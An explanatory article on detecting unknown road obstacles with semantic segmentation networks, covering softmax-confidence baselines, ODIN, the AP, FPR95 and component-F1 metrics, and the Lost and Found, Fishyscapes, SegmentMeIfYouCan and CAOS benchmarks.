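# Detecting unknown obstacles on the road: what the segmentation benchmarks showed about confidence scores and their rivals

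## The task, and how a method is scored

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image one label from a fixed list. For a photograph taken from a car, the labels might include road, car and person. Researchers usually do this with a neural network trained on photographs that people have labelled by hand. They have to choose the list before training starts, and no list covers everything that may turn up on a road. A deer, a lost crate or a mattress that has slid off a trailer fits none of the labels. The network still labels the object's pixels, often with high confidence, so a vehicle that relies on those labels may treat the object as something else.

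An *unknown object* is one that fits none of the classes the network learned to label. An *obstacle* is anything on the drivable road that a vehicle must not hit, whether its class is known or unknown. Papers also use the terms "anomaly" and "out-of-distribution object", but not always in the same sense. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses "anomaly" only for a rare specimen of a known kind, such as an odd type of vehicle, while most benchmark papers use it for an unknown object.

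Three public test sets, Lost and Found (2016), Fishyscapes (2019) and SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021), measure how well a method finds unknown obstacles. The method that needs the least computation uses the network's own confidence as a warning sign, but it did poorly on most of these tests. Other methods look for disagreement among several networks, reconstruct the image and look for errors, train the network on stand-ins for unknown objects, or judge whole regions instead of single pixels. All of these methods give each pixel a number, so the benchmarks can score them the same way.

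### What the network computes

Most of this work starts from Cityscapes, a collection of street images recorded from a moving car in 50 cities, mainly in Germany (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016, *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*). Annotators outlined the contents of 5,000 images in fine detail, which took more than an hour and a half per image. They used 30 classes, of which the benchmark keeps 19 and leaves out the rest as too rare. The 19 cover people (person and rider), vehicles (bicycle, motorcycle, car, bus, truck and train), paved ground (road and sidewalk), structures (building, fence and wall), street furniture (traffic sign, traffic light and pole), vegetation, terrain and sky. *SAFe* (2026) still trains on the same 19.

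Much of what falls outside the 19 classes was labeled void, a category that expressly includes animals, luggage, chairs and movable trash bins. The standard procedure ignores void pixels in both training and scoring, so a dog in a training image gave the network no signal that it was a dog or that it belonged to none of the 19 classes.

A typical segmentation network first shrinks the image to a coarse grid of features and then expands that grid back to full size. At the end it produces 19 numbers for each pixel, one per class. These raw outputs are the *logits*. Writing $f_z^c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ at pixel $z$ of image $x$, the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

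$$\sigma_c(f_z(x)) = \frac{e^{f_z^c(x)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{f_z^{c'}(x)}}$$

The class with the highest probability becomes the pixel's label. Suppose a pixel has a logit of 8 for person, 4 for rider and 0 for each of the other 17 classes. The exponentials are about 2,981, 55 and 1, and dividing each by the sum over all 19 classes gives person a probability of 97.7%. The 19 probabilities always add up to one, so no probability can be assigned to "none of these".

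*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) opens with an example in which a leading segmentation network labelled a tiger as a person with high confidence. The journal version (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2021) uses a different image, in which the network labels part of an unfamiliar object as street sign and part as road, and is confident in both labels.

A network that segments ordinary scenes well can still fail on unknown objects. Segmentation is usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which for each class divides the number of pixels the network labels correctly by the number that either the network or the annotator assigned to that class. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested softmax confidence on a network with a mean IoU of 90.3% on the Cityscapes validation images, and softmax confidence was still among the weaker methods in the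 comparison. IoU on Cityscapes does not measure performance on unknown objects, because the calculation excludes the void pixels.

### From a score to two pixel measures

An *anomaly score* is a number $s_z(x)$ for each pixel, higher where the method takes the pixel to belong to an unknown object. The simplest one subtracts the top softmax probability from one:

$$s_z(x) = 1 - \max_c \sigma_c(f_z(x))$$

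For the invented pixel above this gives 0.023, a low score, and if the pixel belongs to a tiger the method has missed it.

Nobody can specify the correct uncertainty for a pixel, so Blum and colleagues test the score on a substitute task. They flag every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold $\delta$ and compare the flagged pixels with those that people marked as anomalous. This puts methods that measure uncertainty in general at a disadvantage. A high score at the blurred edge between a kerb and a road may be justified, but it counts as a false alarm.

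Let $Y_1$ be the set of truly anomalous pixels, $Y_0$ the set of normal ones and $\hat{Y}(\delta)$ the flagged ones. Two ratios describe the outcome:

$$\text{precision}(\delta) = \frac{|Y_1 \cap \hat{Y}(\delta)|}{|\hat{Y}(\delta)|}, \qquad \text{recall}(\delta) = \frac{|Y_1 \cap \hat{Y}(\delta)|}{|Y_1|}$$

Precision is the share of flagged pixels that deserved it, and recall the share of anomalous pixels that the method caught. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. *Average precision* (AP), which Chan and colleagues call AuPRC, is the area under the curve that this trade traces out:

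$$\text{AP} = \int \text{precision} \; d\,\text{recall}$$

AP can be computed by going down the ranking from the highest score, noting the precision at each anomalous pixel, and averaging those values. With ten pixels, two of them anomalous and ranked first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4 and the AP is 75%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a method can get a perfect AP even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities, provided that every anomalous pixel scores higher than every normal one. Shoeb and colleagues pool the pixels of the whole test set into one ranking, so a method also loses AP if its scores run high on one street and low on another.

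AP rewards a clean top of the list. For a vehicle, what happens at the bottom matters too, where the last and hardest obstacle pixels lie. *FPR95* looks only there. It takes the threshold $\delta'$ at which recall reaches 95% and gives the share of normal pixels that the method flags at that point:

$$\text{FPR95} = \frac{|Y_0 \cap \hat{Y}(\delta')|}{|Y_0|} \quad \text{where} \quad \text{recall}(\delta') = 0.95$$

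A lower FPR95 is better. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan both rank methods chiefly by AP, and also report FPR95 because it matters for safety. Both metrics remain standard, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) describes them as the field's primary measures.

### What a false-alarm rate means when obstacles are rare

Even an FPR95 of a few per cent means many false positives, because normal pixels vastly outnumber obstacle pixels. On RoadObstacle21, the part of SegmentMeIfYouCan that deals with objects on the road, obstacles make up 0.12% of all image pixels and the surrounding road 39.08%. The rest lies outside the road and is not scored. Out of 100,000 scored pixels, about 306 belong to obstacles and 99,694 to the road.

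At 95% recall, a method catches 291 of the 306 obstacle pixels. Chan and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 16.6% for softmax confidence. At that rate, the 99,694 road pixels produce about 16,550 false alarms, so only 291 of the 16,841 flagged pixels are obstacles, a precision of a little under 2%. The best method in the same comparison, which trains on stand-ins for unknown objects, had an FPR95 of 0.8%. It raises about 800 false alarms, for a precision of about 27%, so nearly three of every four pixels it flags are still road.

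This imbalance is also why Blum and colleagues reject the more familiar ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. Both methods in the example would look reasonably good on it, because the huge number of road pixels in the denominator keeps the false positive rate small. Precision depends instead on how many false alarms there are for each true find.

The problem grows as anomalies become rarer. *ReinSeg* (2026) detects unknown objects in laser scans, using camera images as further evidence. Its evaluation covers 193,879,969 points, of which 87,499 are anomalous, roughly one in 2,200. Each percentage point of FPR95 is therefore about 1.9 million falsely flagged points, and the paper reports the absolute count as well as the rate.

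### The level of pure chance

A random score gives a baseline for both measures. At any threshold, it flags the same fraction of anomalous pixels as of normal ones. At every level of recall, its precision therefore equals the share of all pixels that are anomalous, so the area under the precision-recall curve (AP) equals that share too. When a random score catches 95% of the anomalous pixels, it also flags 95% of the normal ones, so its FPR95 is 95%. In Blum and colleagues' results on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a random score has an AP of 0.3% and an FPR95 of 95%.

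The score expected from random guessing therefore differs between test sets. The pixel shares below come from Chan and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Test set | Anomalous or obstacle pixels, share of image | Other scored pixels, share of image | AP of a random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 13.83% | 82.17% | 14.4% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.12% | 39.08% | 0.31% |
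| Lost and Found, images with known classes as obstacles removed | 0.12% | 15.31% | 0.78% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation images | 0.23% | 81.13% | 0.28% |

RoadAnomaly21, the other part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, has large objects anywhere in the image, and random scoring gets an AP of 14.4% on it. Softmax confidence gets 28.0% there, about twice chance, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, about fifty times chance. These ratios should be compared with care, because even a perfect method could reach only about seven times chance on RoadAnomaly21. Even so, an AP in the high teens is only slightly above chance on RoadAnomaly21 and far above it on RoadObstacle21.

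### Counting objects instead of pixels

AP and FPR95 weight each object by its area. Anomalous objects in RoadAnomaly21 range from 0.5% to 40% of the image, so in images of equal size the largest counts as much as eighty of the smallest, and a method could miss many small objects with little effect on its score. Those misses would matter to a driver, so Chan and colleagues add a measure that counts objects, or more exactly *components*, which are connected patches of pixels with the same label. Diagonal neighbours count as connected.

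The measure first needs to decide whether a method has found a given object $k$. Ordinary IoU is too strict for this when two objects stand close together and the method covers both with one patch. The adjusted version, *sIoU*, takes the union $\hat{K}(k)$ of all predicted patches that touch $k$, and leaves out of the denominator the pixels $A(k)$ that belong to other true objects:

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

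If one predicted patch covers two crates of 100 pixels each and the two-pixel gap between them, the IoU for each crate is 100/202, just under 50%, while its sIoU is 100/102, or 98%. Whether the system detects one crate or two hardly matters for a car that has to brake or steer round them, so long as the system marks the right part of the road.

False alarms need a rule of their own. For a predicted patch $\hat{k}$, the positive predictive value is the share of its pixels that lie on true objects:

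$$\text{PPV}(\hat{k}) = \frac{|\hat{k} \cap K(\hat{k})|}{|\hat{k}|}$$

where $K(\hat{k})$ is the union of the true objects that it touches. Given a cut-off $\tau$, an object counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds $\tau$ and as missed (FN) if not, and a predicted patch counts as a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is $\tau$ or less. The *component F1* combines the three counts:

$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\text{TP}(\tau) + \text{FN}(\tau) + \text{FP}(\tau)}$$

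The headline figure averages F1 over eleven values of $\tau$, from 0.25 to 0.75. At $\tau = 0.5$, softmax confidence found 62 of the 388 obstacles in RoadObstacle21 and raised 1,503 false alarms, for an F1 of 6.3%. The method with the FPR95 of 0.8% found 211 and raised 158 false alarms, for an F1 of 55.7%. It missed nearly half the obstacles at this threshold, although its pixel-level AP was 85.1%.

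Component F1, unlike AP, requires turning the scores into patches first. By default, the benchmark picks the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test set, then deletes predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels on RoadObstacle21 or 500 on RoadAnomaly21. Teams may submit their own patches instead. The default threshold is chosen using the true labels, as is the one for FPR95. An engineer would have to set the threshold before the car met the obstacle, so performance on the road would probably be somewhat worse than either figure suggests.

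A method can do well on two of the three measures and badly on the third. In the results that Shoeb and colleagues collected for the reduced Lost and Found set, a method called LR has the second-highest AP of sixteen methods (83.7%) and the highest component F1 (72.6%), but its FPR95 is 100%. LR ranks most obstacle pixels well above the road, but it places more than 5% of them at the very bottom of its ranking, so any threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels also flags practically the entire road.

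## Three benchmarks and what each counts as unknown

All of these measures compare a method's scores with hand-drawn labels, and the labelling rules differ between test sets. A child on the road counts as an obstacle in Lost and Found. Blum and colleagues reused the same recordings for Fishyscapes but dropped the sequences with children, because "person" is one of the 19 Cityscapes classes and a network trained on those classes should already recognise a child. A method that overlooks children therefore loses points only on Lost and Found.

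### Lost and Found

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) aims to detect cargo that has fallen off vehicles. It cites an estimate that road debris causes 25,000 crashes a year in the United States. Its recordings show pallets, tyres, footballs, toy cars and similar objects, filmed with a pair of cameras mounted 21 cm apart. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that the recordings come from the Stuttgart area, mostly from housing areas, industrial areas and car parks.

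The collection has 112 video sequences. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. The training set has 1,036 of these frames from eight locations, and the test set has 1,068 from five other locations. Annotators outlined each obstacle finely and the free road coarsely, and left everything else unlabelled. Pinggera and colleagues treated some objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and left them out of their results.

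Their own detection method uses no list of classes. It relies on *disparity*, the sideways shift of a point between the left and the right image, which is larger for nearer points. On a flat road the disparity grows from the top of a small image patch to the bottom, because the lower rows show nearer ground. On an upright surface it stays roughly constant. For each patch, the method fits one plane that could be road (hypothesis $H_f$) and one that could be the face of an obstacle ($H_o$). The road plane may tilt up to 25 degrees from its reference orientation and the obstacle plane up to 45 degrees. Each plane predicts how the patch should look in the other camera's image, and the difference in brightness between prediction and image shows how well the plane fits. The patch counts as an obstacle if

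$$\ln p(I; \hat\theta_o, H_o) - \ln p(I; \hat\theta_f, H_f) > \ln \gamma$$

where $I$ is the pair of images, $\hat\theta_o$ and $\hat\theta_f$ are the best-fitting planes and $\gamma$ is the threshold. The method reports nothing for patches with too little texture to match.

A faster version assumes that the plane does not lean sideways, so that the disparity $d$ depends only on the row:

$$d = a\bar{y} + b$$

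Here $\bar{y}$ is the height of the row within the patch, $a$ the slope and $b$ the offset. Because only $a$ and $b$ have to be fitted, the core computation took 50 ms per image, compared with about 500 ms for the original version on images of reduced size. A further step groups the obstacle points into upright boxes. At about three false boxes per frame, the method covered roughly 40% of the obstacle pixels, with every object weighted equally. It could find obstacles 5 cm high from 20 m away, but it and the three older or slower methods in the comparison all missed a square timber lying low on the road.

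For this purpose it made sense to label children and bicycles as obstacles. The trouble began when other researchers used the set to test whether networks trained on Cityscapes recognise unknown objects. Chan and colleagues point out that the Cityscapes training images contain children and bicycles, and that the labels are not even consistent, since other people in the scenes do not count as anomalies. They removed the images with children, bicycles or faulty labels and called the rest "LostAndFound-NoKnown". This reduced the test part from 1,203 images to 1,043 and from 1,864 labelled objects to 1,709. (Their starting figure of 1,203 does not match the 1,068 test frames in the original paper.)

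Counts of the object types in Lost and Found also differ. Chan and colleagues give nine, or seven after their filtering, and criticise the set for its low diversity. Pinggera and colleagues give 37, of which 35 appear in the test part, and Bogdoll and colleagues count 42 including humans. Pinggera and colleagues also report that nine of the test objects never appear in the training part, which may explain why Chan and colleagues give nine. If so, that figure understates the variety of the test set, but it is the right one for a network trained on the Lost and Found training images, because those images include the other 26 test objects.

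The test is smaller than its number of frames suggests, because the frames come from 61 sequences. Chan and colleagues show one sequence that contributes 18 frames, several of them nearly identical. If a method fails on the object in such a sequence, the same failure is counted many times. The weather is clear throughout and the camera set-up is the same as for Cityscapes, so few of the road surfaces are new to a network trained on Cityscapes. All labels are public, so teams can tune a method on the same objects they use to report results.

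### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, designed Fishyscapes to make it harder for teams to fit their methods to the test data. Normal street images are public, and if the anomalous images were public too, a team could train a classifier to separate the two collections. It would score well even if it failed on every other kind of object, and nobody could tell from the score. The organisers therefore released only small validation sets, kept the test data private and ran the teams' programs themselves. They also asked teams to use the validation images only for tuning parameters, not for training.

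The benchmark has three parts. For *Static*, Blum and colleagues pasted objects from Pascal VOC, a general collection of labelled photographs, into images from the Cityscapes validation set. The objects came from 12 classes that do not occur in Cityscapes: aeroplane, bird, boat, bottle, cat, chair, cow, dog, horse, sheep, sofa and television. *Static* has 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones. Software chose each object's size and position at random, placing mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. Objects could appear anywhere except on the recording car. Blum and colleagues wanted every pixel to be about equally likely to be anomalous, so the objects do not follow the layout of the street, and a cow may appear against a house front.

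The underlying Cityscapes images are public, so an entrant could store them and subtract the original from each test image, leaving only the pasted object. To prevent this, Blum and colleagues added artificial fog to a random selection of the images. They also excluded pixels labelled void in Cityscapes from scoring, since some of these may already show unknown objects.

*Web* uses the same procedure with objects from the internet. A script uses a list of keywords to find recently uploaded pictures with a transparent background, and a person removes unsuitable ones, such as those with decorative borders. Blum and colleagues planned to renew this part every three months and run all submitted programs on each new version. Each program would then be tested on objects that its developers could not have seen when they submitted it. A method that had only learned the objects in the other parts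 should score worse on the new ones, and the fixed parts would still allow comparison between methods submitted at different times.

The first renewal showed a weakness in this plan. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues changed the objects and improved the pasting by adding motion blur, blur that depends on distance, and glow to imitate overexposure. One method, which scores how unusual the network's internal features are, fell from an AP of 78.9% to 41.9%, while a classifier trained on the Cityscapes void pixels rose from 52.9% to 56.8%. Blum and colleagues take the drop after the improved pasting as a sign that feature-based methods are sensitive to visual appearance. The feature-based method's March score may therefore have owed much to how the objects were pasted, but the objects changed at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

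The third part, *Fishyscapes Lost and Found*, uses real objects, so it provides a check on methods that detect the pasting instead of the object. The original labels covered only the obstacles and the road. Blum and colleagues considered this too easy, because an object's texture makes it easier to tell from plain asphalt than from a building. They therefore labelled every part of the image as object, background (anything that fits a Cityscapes class) or void (everything else). They dropped the sequences with children and bicycles, thinned out repetitive sequences and removed images without objects. That left 100 public images and 275 for the hidden test, with the two sets taken from separate locations.

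This set is less well hidden than the pasted sets. Its frames and their original obstacle outlines were already public as part of Lost and Found, so Blum and colleagues could hide only their selection of frames and the new labels. The set also has the same weather and small range of objects as the original. Chan and colleagues count seven types of object in the public part.

### CAOS

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the CAOS benchmark in 2019, with two test sets that avoid pasting objects into images in different ways. *StreetHazards* comes from the driving simulator CARLA. Bogdoll and colleagues report that it has 1,500 test images with 250 inserted objects, recorded in two simulated towns absent from the training images. The weather and time of day vary, but most of the objects are in places that do not matter for driving.

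*BDD-Anomaly* consists of real images from BDD100K, a large collection of American street scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues moved every image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train into a test set of 810 images and treated those three classes as unknown. The test is fair for a network trained only on the remaining BDD100K images. But a network trained on Cityscapes has already learned to label all three classes, so it would be expected to mark as unknown objects it can correctly identify. For this reason, and because they found mislabeled trains and bicycles, Chan and colleagues ran no experiments on BDD-Anomaly.

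A held-out class may also closely resemble one that stays in training, as a train resembles a bus. Bogdoll and colleagues describe a later dataset, Vistas-NP, that avoids this problem by holding out all human classes together.

### "Never seen in training" and "must not be hit"

SegmentMeIfYouCan came from a group at the University of Wuppertal, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zürich that included Hermann Blum of Fishyscapes. Chan and colleagues divided the problem into two tasks and built a separate set of images for each. In anomaly segmentation, a method should find every unknown object anywhere in the image. In obstacle segmentation, it should find every obstacle on the road, known or unknown.

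Under the Cityscapes classes, a child crossing the street is an obstacle but not an anomaly, an aeroplane in the sky is an anomaly but not an obstacle, and a lost crate on the road is both. Deciding whether something is an anomaly requires the list of training classes, whereas the stereo method of Pinggera and colleagues finds obstacles from geometry alone.

Chan and colleagues added the obstacle task partly because it is hard to define what counts as an anomaly. It is unclear whether a rickshaw or a van is an unknown object or an unusual car. Objects in the void regions of Cityscapes are also doubtful cases, since they appear in the training images. These questions do not matter when a car just needs a clear road. The obstacle task still requires deciding which things on the road are harmless, though. Pinggera and colleagues made an exception for very flat objects. Chan and colleagues label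 every object enclosed by the road surface as an obstacle, and patches of road that merely look different as drivable.

*RoadAnomaly21*, the dataset for the anomaly task, has 100 test images from the web with 262 labelled objects of 26 types. It extends a smaller collection that some of its creators published in 2019. They removed poor images, corrected labels and added 68 new pictures. Nobody placed the objects for the photographs, and each image shows a different scene. Of the 100 images, 59 show only animals, 23 show only unusual vehicles such as tractors or jet skis, 7 show both, and 11 show other things such as tents and cones. An average over the set therefore depends heavily on how well a method finds animals.

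The annotators labelled anything that fits the definition of one of the 19 Cityscapes classes as "not anomaly" and objects that clearly do not fit as "anomaly". They used "void" for ambiguous cases and for things of little interest in a street scene, such as mountains, water and street lights. At least three people reviewed each image. These rules make the set cleaner but exclude many of the borderline cases a car would meet.

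*RoadObstacle21*, the set for the obstacle task, has 327 test images from Germany and Switzerland with 388 obstacles of 31 types. The researchers photographed 222 of the images for this benchmark and took the other 105 from an earlier project. They chose objects that could plausibly lie on a road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and photographed them at distances that differ noticeably between images of the same scene. Chan and colleagues compare one sequence from the set with a repetitive one from Lost and Found, and at most six frames of their sequence are in the test. The road surfaces include gravel, brick, cracked asphalt and wet road that reflects the sun. Scoring covers only the road, so false alarms on pavements or buildings don't count against a method.

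RoadObstacle21 covers only part of the task it was made for. Chan and colleagues chose only obstacles that are also unknown objects, because most methods at the time looked for unknown objects, and they filtered Lost and Found for the same reason. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method finds known obstacles, and one that missed every pedestrian and bicycle on the road could still get a perfect score.

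The heading "never seen in training" refers only to objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, not to objects absent from all of a network's training data. Chan and colleagues recommend a network trained on Cityscapes, but they let entrants choose the network and training data, and they allow extra images of objects outside the 19 classes. A network could therefore have trained on thousands of images of cows before being tested on one, provided that "cow" was not one of its segmentation classes.

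Entrants to SegmentMeIfYouCan can download the test images, run their methods themselves and submit the predictions; only the labels are hidden. This takes less effort than submitting a program, but it lets entrants look at the objects before they finish a method. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that methods may overfit to the benchmark even with hidden labels. They also say that both sets are far too small to certify a system for use on the road, and that RoadObstacle21 has a strong European bias in its roads and objects.

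### The sets side by side

The table below gives anomalous pixels as a share of scored pixels only. The Fishyscapes shares are the APs that Blum and colleagues report for random scores, and the others are calculated from pixel counts in Chan and colleagues.

| Test set | Test images (public extras) | Anomalous share of scored pixels | Objects | Weather and light | Hidden from entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
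| Lost and Found | 1,068 or 1,203, depending on the source (1,036 for training) | 0.78%, after filtering | Real, on the road | Clear | Nothing |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 (30) | 2.5% | Pasted | Clear, with artificial fog in some images | Images and labels |
| Fishyscapes Web | About as many pixels as Static | 2.6% in March 2019, 2.8% in June | Pasted, renewable | Similar to Static | Images and labels |
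| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 275 (100) | 0.3% | Real | Clear | Selection of frames and new labels |
| StreetHazards | 1,500 | Not given | Simulated | Varied | Nothing |
| BDD-Anomaly | 810 | 1.0% | Real, three held-out classes | Clear, rain, snow and night | Nothing |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 (10) | 14.4% | Real, from the web | Clear and snow | Labels |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 (30) | 0.31% | Real, placed on the road | Daytime, with dry, wet and snow-lined roads | Labels |

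Chan and colleagues list night among the conditions in RoadObstacle21, but none of the seven road-surface groups that make up its 327 images is a night group. The 85 night and snowstorm images form an extra track, which they left out of their main comparison because the scenes differ too much from the training data. The headline scores on RoadObstacle21 therefore come only from daytime images.

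## The view that the network's own confidence is enough

A segmentation network computes a probability for every label at every pixel, so the simplest way to look for unknown objects is to flag pixels whose top probability is low. This requires no second network, retraining or pictures of unknown objects. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) supported this method in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, using classifiers that label whole images, texts or speech sounds. They found that wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs tend to get a lower top probability than correct answers on familiar inputs.

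In the image tests, each classifier learned from one collection of pictures and was then given pictures from another. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher top probability than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50%. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of scenes, AUROC was 95% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 91% for one trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The top probability also separated the networks' correct answers from their mistakes, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

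Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim that the probabilities themselves are accurate. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 90%, because real digits usually got an even higher probability. The method was less reliable when the unfamiliar material resembled the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for telling weblogs from newspaper text was only 61%, as the two are written in a similar style.

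This score, the *maximum softmax probability*, was still used as a general baseline five years later. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as "nontrivial to surpass".

### Entropy and ODIN

The top probability says nothing about how the rest is divided. *Softmax entropy* uses all the probabilities:

$$H_z(x) = -\sum_c \sigma_c(f_z(x)) \, \log \sigma_c(f_z(x))$$

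Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes share it equally. Suppose one pixel's probability is split evenly between two classes, and another pixel has half on one class and a quarter on each of two others. Both have a top probability of 50%, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.04 for the second.

*ODIN* changes the input and the softmax before reading off the top probability. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide all logits by a number $T$, the *temperature*:

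$$S_c(x;T) = \frac{e^{f^c(x)/T}}{\sum_{c'} e^{f^{c'}(x)/T}}$$

They tried temperatures up to 1,000. At $T = 1000$, the pixel from the earlier example, with logits of 8, 4 and seventeen zeros, has a top probability of 5.30% instead of 97.7%. That is hardly more than the 5.26% of an even split over 19 classes, but the small differences that remain still rank the inputs. For large $T$ and $N$ classes, the top probability is approximately

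$$\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{f^{\max}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $f^{\max}$ is the highest logit and $\bar f$ the average of all of them. The ranking then depends on how far the top class stands above the average class, whereas at $T = 1$ it depends mostly on the lead over the closest rivals.

The second step shifts every input value by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability:

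$$\tilde x = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\right)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. Liang and colleagues found that this can raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. They report the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. (The road benchmarks' FPR95 swaps the roles of familiar and unfamiliar.) For one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut this share from 34.7% to 4.3%. In harder cases, many unfamiliar images still passed. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and shrunken photographs of other objects as the unfamiliar one, the share fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

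Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ using 1,000 images set aside from each unfamiliar collection. They report that the choice of unfamiliar images for tuning seemed to matter little. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, still left ODIN out of their road tests because they did not want any method tuned on anomalies. ODIN also takes more computation than the plain score, since finding the direction of the shift requires a backward pass through the network. Blum and colleagues did not have enough graphics memory to do this with their large segmentation network. Temperature alone improved the results very little in their early experiments, so they did not pursue ODIN further.

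### Results on road images

On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Blum and colleagues measured an AP of 1.8% for maximum softmax probability and 2.9% for entropy, against 0.3% for chance. Both scores had an FPR95 of 44.8%. The leaderboard reproduced in *Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) still gave practically the same figures. On the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, the two scores reached an AP of 12.9% and 15.4%, against 2.5% for chance.

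The results on the Web part of Fishyscapes offer one point in favour of softmax. Between the March and June versions, the AP of maximum softmax probability barely changed (17.7% and 17.8%), while that of the leading feature-based method fell by almost half. The softmax score was low both times, but it did not seem to depend on how the objects were pasted.

Chan and colleagues tested both ODIN and the plain score on four sets of real images. All figures are percentages, and F1 is the component F1 averaged over the eleven cut-offs.

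| Test set | Chance AP | Softmax: AP / FPR95 / F1 | ODIN: AP / FPR95 / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4 | 28.0 / 72.0 / 5.9 | 33.1 / 71.7 / 6.0 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.31 | 15.7 / 16.6 / 6.9 | 21.2 / 15.4 / 10.0 |
| Lost and Found, reduced set | 0.78 | 30.1 / 33.2 / 13.4 | 51.0 / 30.7 / 38.1 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation images | 0.28 | 5.6 / 40.5 / 1.8 | 15.5 / 38.4 / 9.7 |

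ODIN has a higher AP than the plain softmax score on every set, and it nearly triples the component F1 on the reduced Lost and Found set. But it lowers FPR95 by less than three points on every set, and by only 0.3 on RoadAnomaly21. ODIN therefore improves the top of the ranking much more than the bottom. On RoadObstacle21, the plain softmax score beat Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble, two ways of measuring a network's uncertainty that take more computation.

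These results look much worse than those of 2016 partly because they use a different measure. Jung and colleagues report that softmax confidence had an AUROC of 87.0% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, within the range Hendrycks and Gimpel had found for images, but an AP of only 6.0%. Unfamiliar images made up roughly half or more of each 2016 image test, whereas unknown obstacles make up only a few pixels in a thousand in the road images. This rarity lowers AP but not AUROC.

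### Why an unknown object can get high confidence

During training, the network's loss at a pixel with true class $y$ is $-\log \sigma_y(f_z(x))$. The loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches one, so training pushes the network towards confidence wherever it can get the label right. It also penalises confident mistakes, but only on labelled pixels of the 19 classes. No term in the loss asks for low confidence on anything else. If the network is unsure about a deer, that is a side effect of what it learned about people, cars and vegetation. (Researchers can add such a term by training for high entropy on stand-in unknowns, but the network then needs new training.)

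The softmax function also throws information away. Adding the same constant $a$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f^c + a}}{\sum_{c'} e^{f^{c'} + a}} = \frac{e^a e^{f^c}}{e^a \sum_{c'} e^{f^{c'}}} = \sigma_c(f)$$

In a network with three classes, a pixel with logits (2, −4, −4) and a pixel with logits (12, 6, 6) both get a probability of 0.995 for the first class, because its logit is 6 higher than the other two in both cases. If a high logit means that the pixel's features fit a class well, the second pixel fits the first class very well, while the first pixel may fit all three classes badly and the first class only less badly than the others. Maximum softmax probability and entropy are the same for both pixels, and they remain the same if the logits are divided by a temperature, since the differences between the logits stay equal.

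A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) points to a further weakness, which concerns inputs far from the training data. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within region $l$ its logits are an affine function, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$. When an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, the product eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$, so the lead of the top class over the others grows without limit and its probability tends to one.

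With two classes and a lead of $0.1\alpha$, for example, the top probability is 73% at $\alpha = 10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 100$. A higher temperature only delays the rise. The theorem holds for almost every starting input $x$, provided no $V^l$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues regard as a very weak condition. It covers convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

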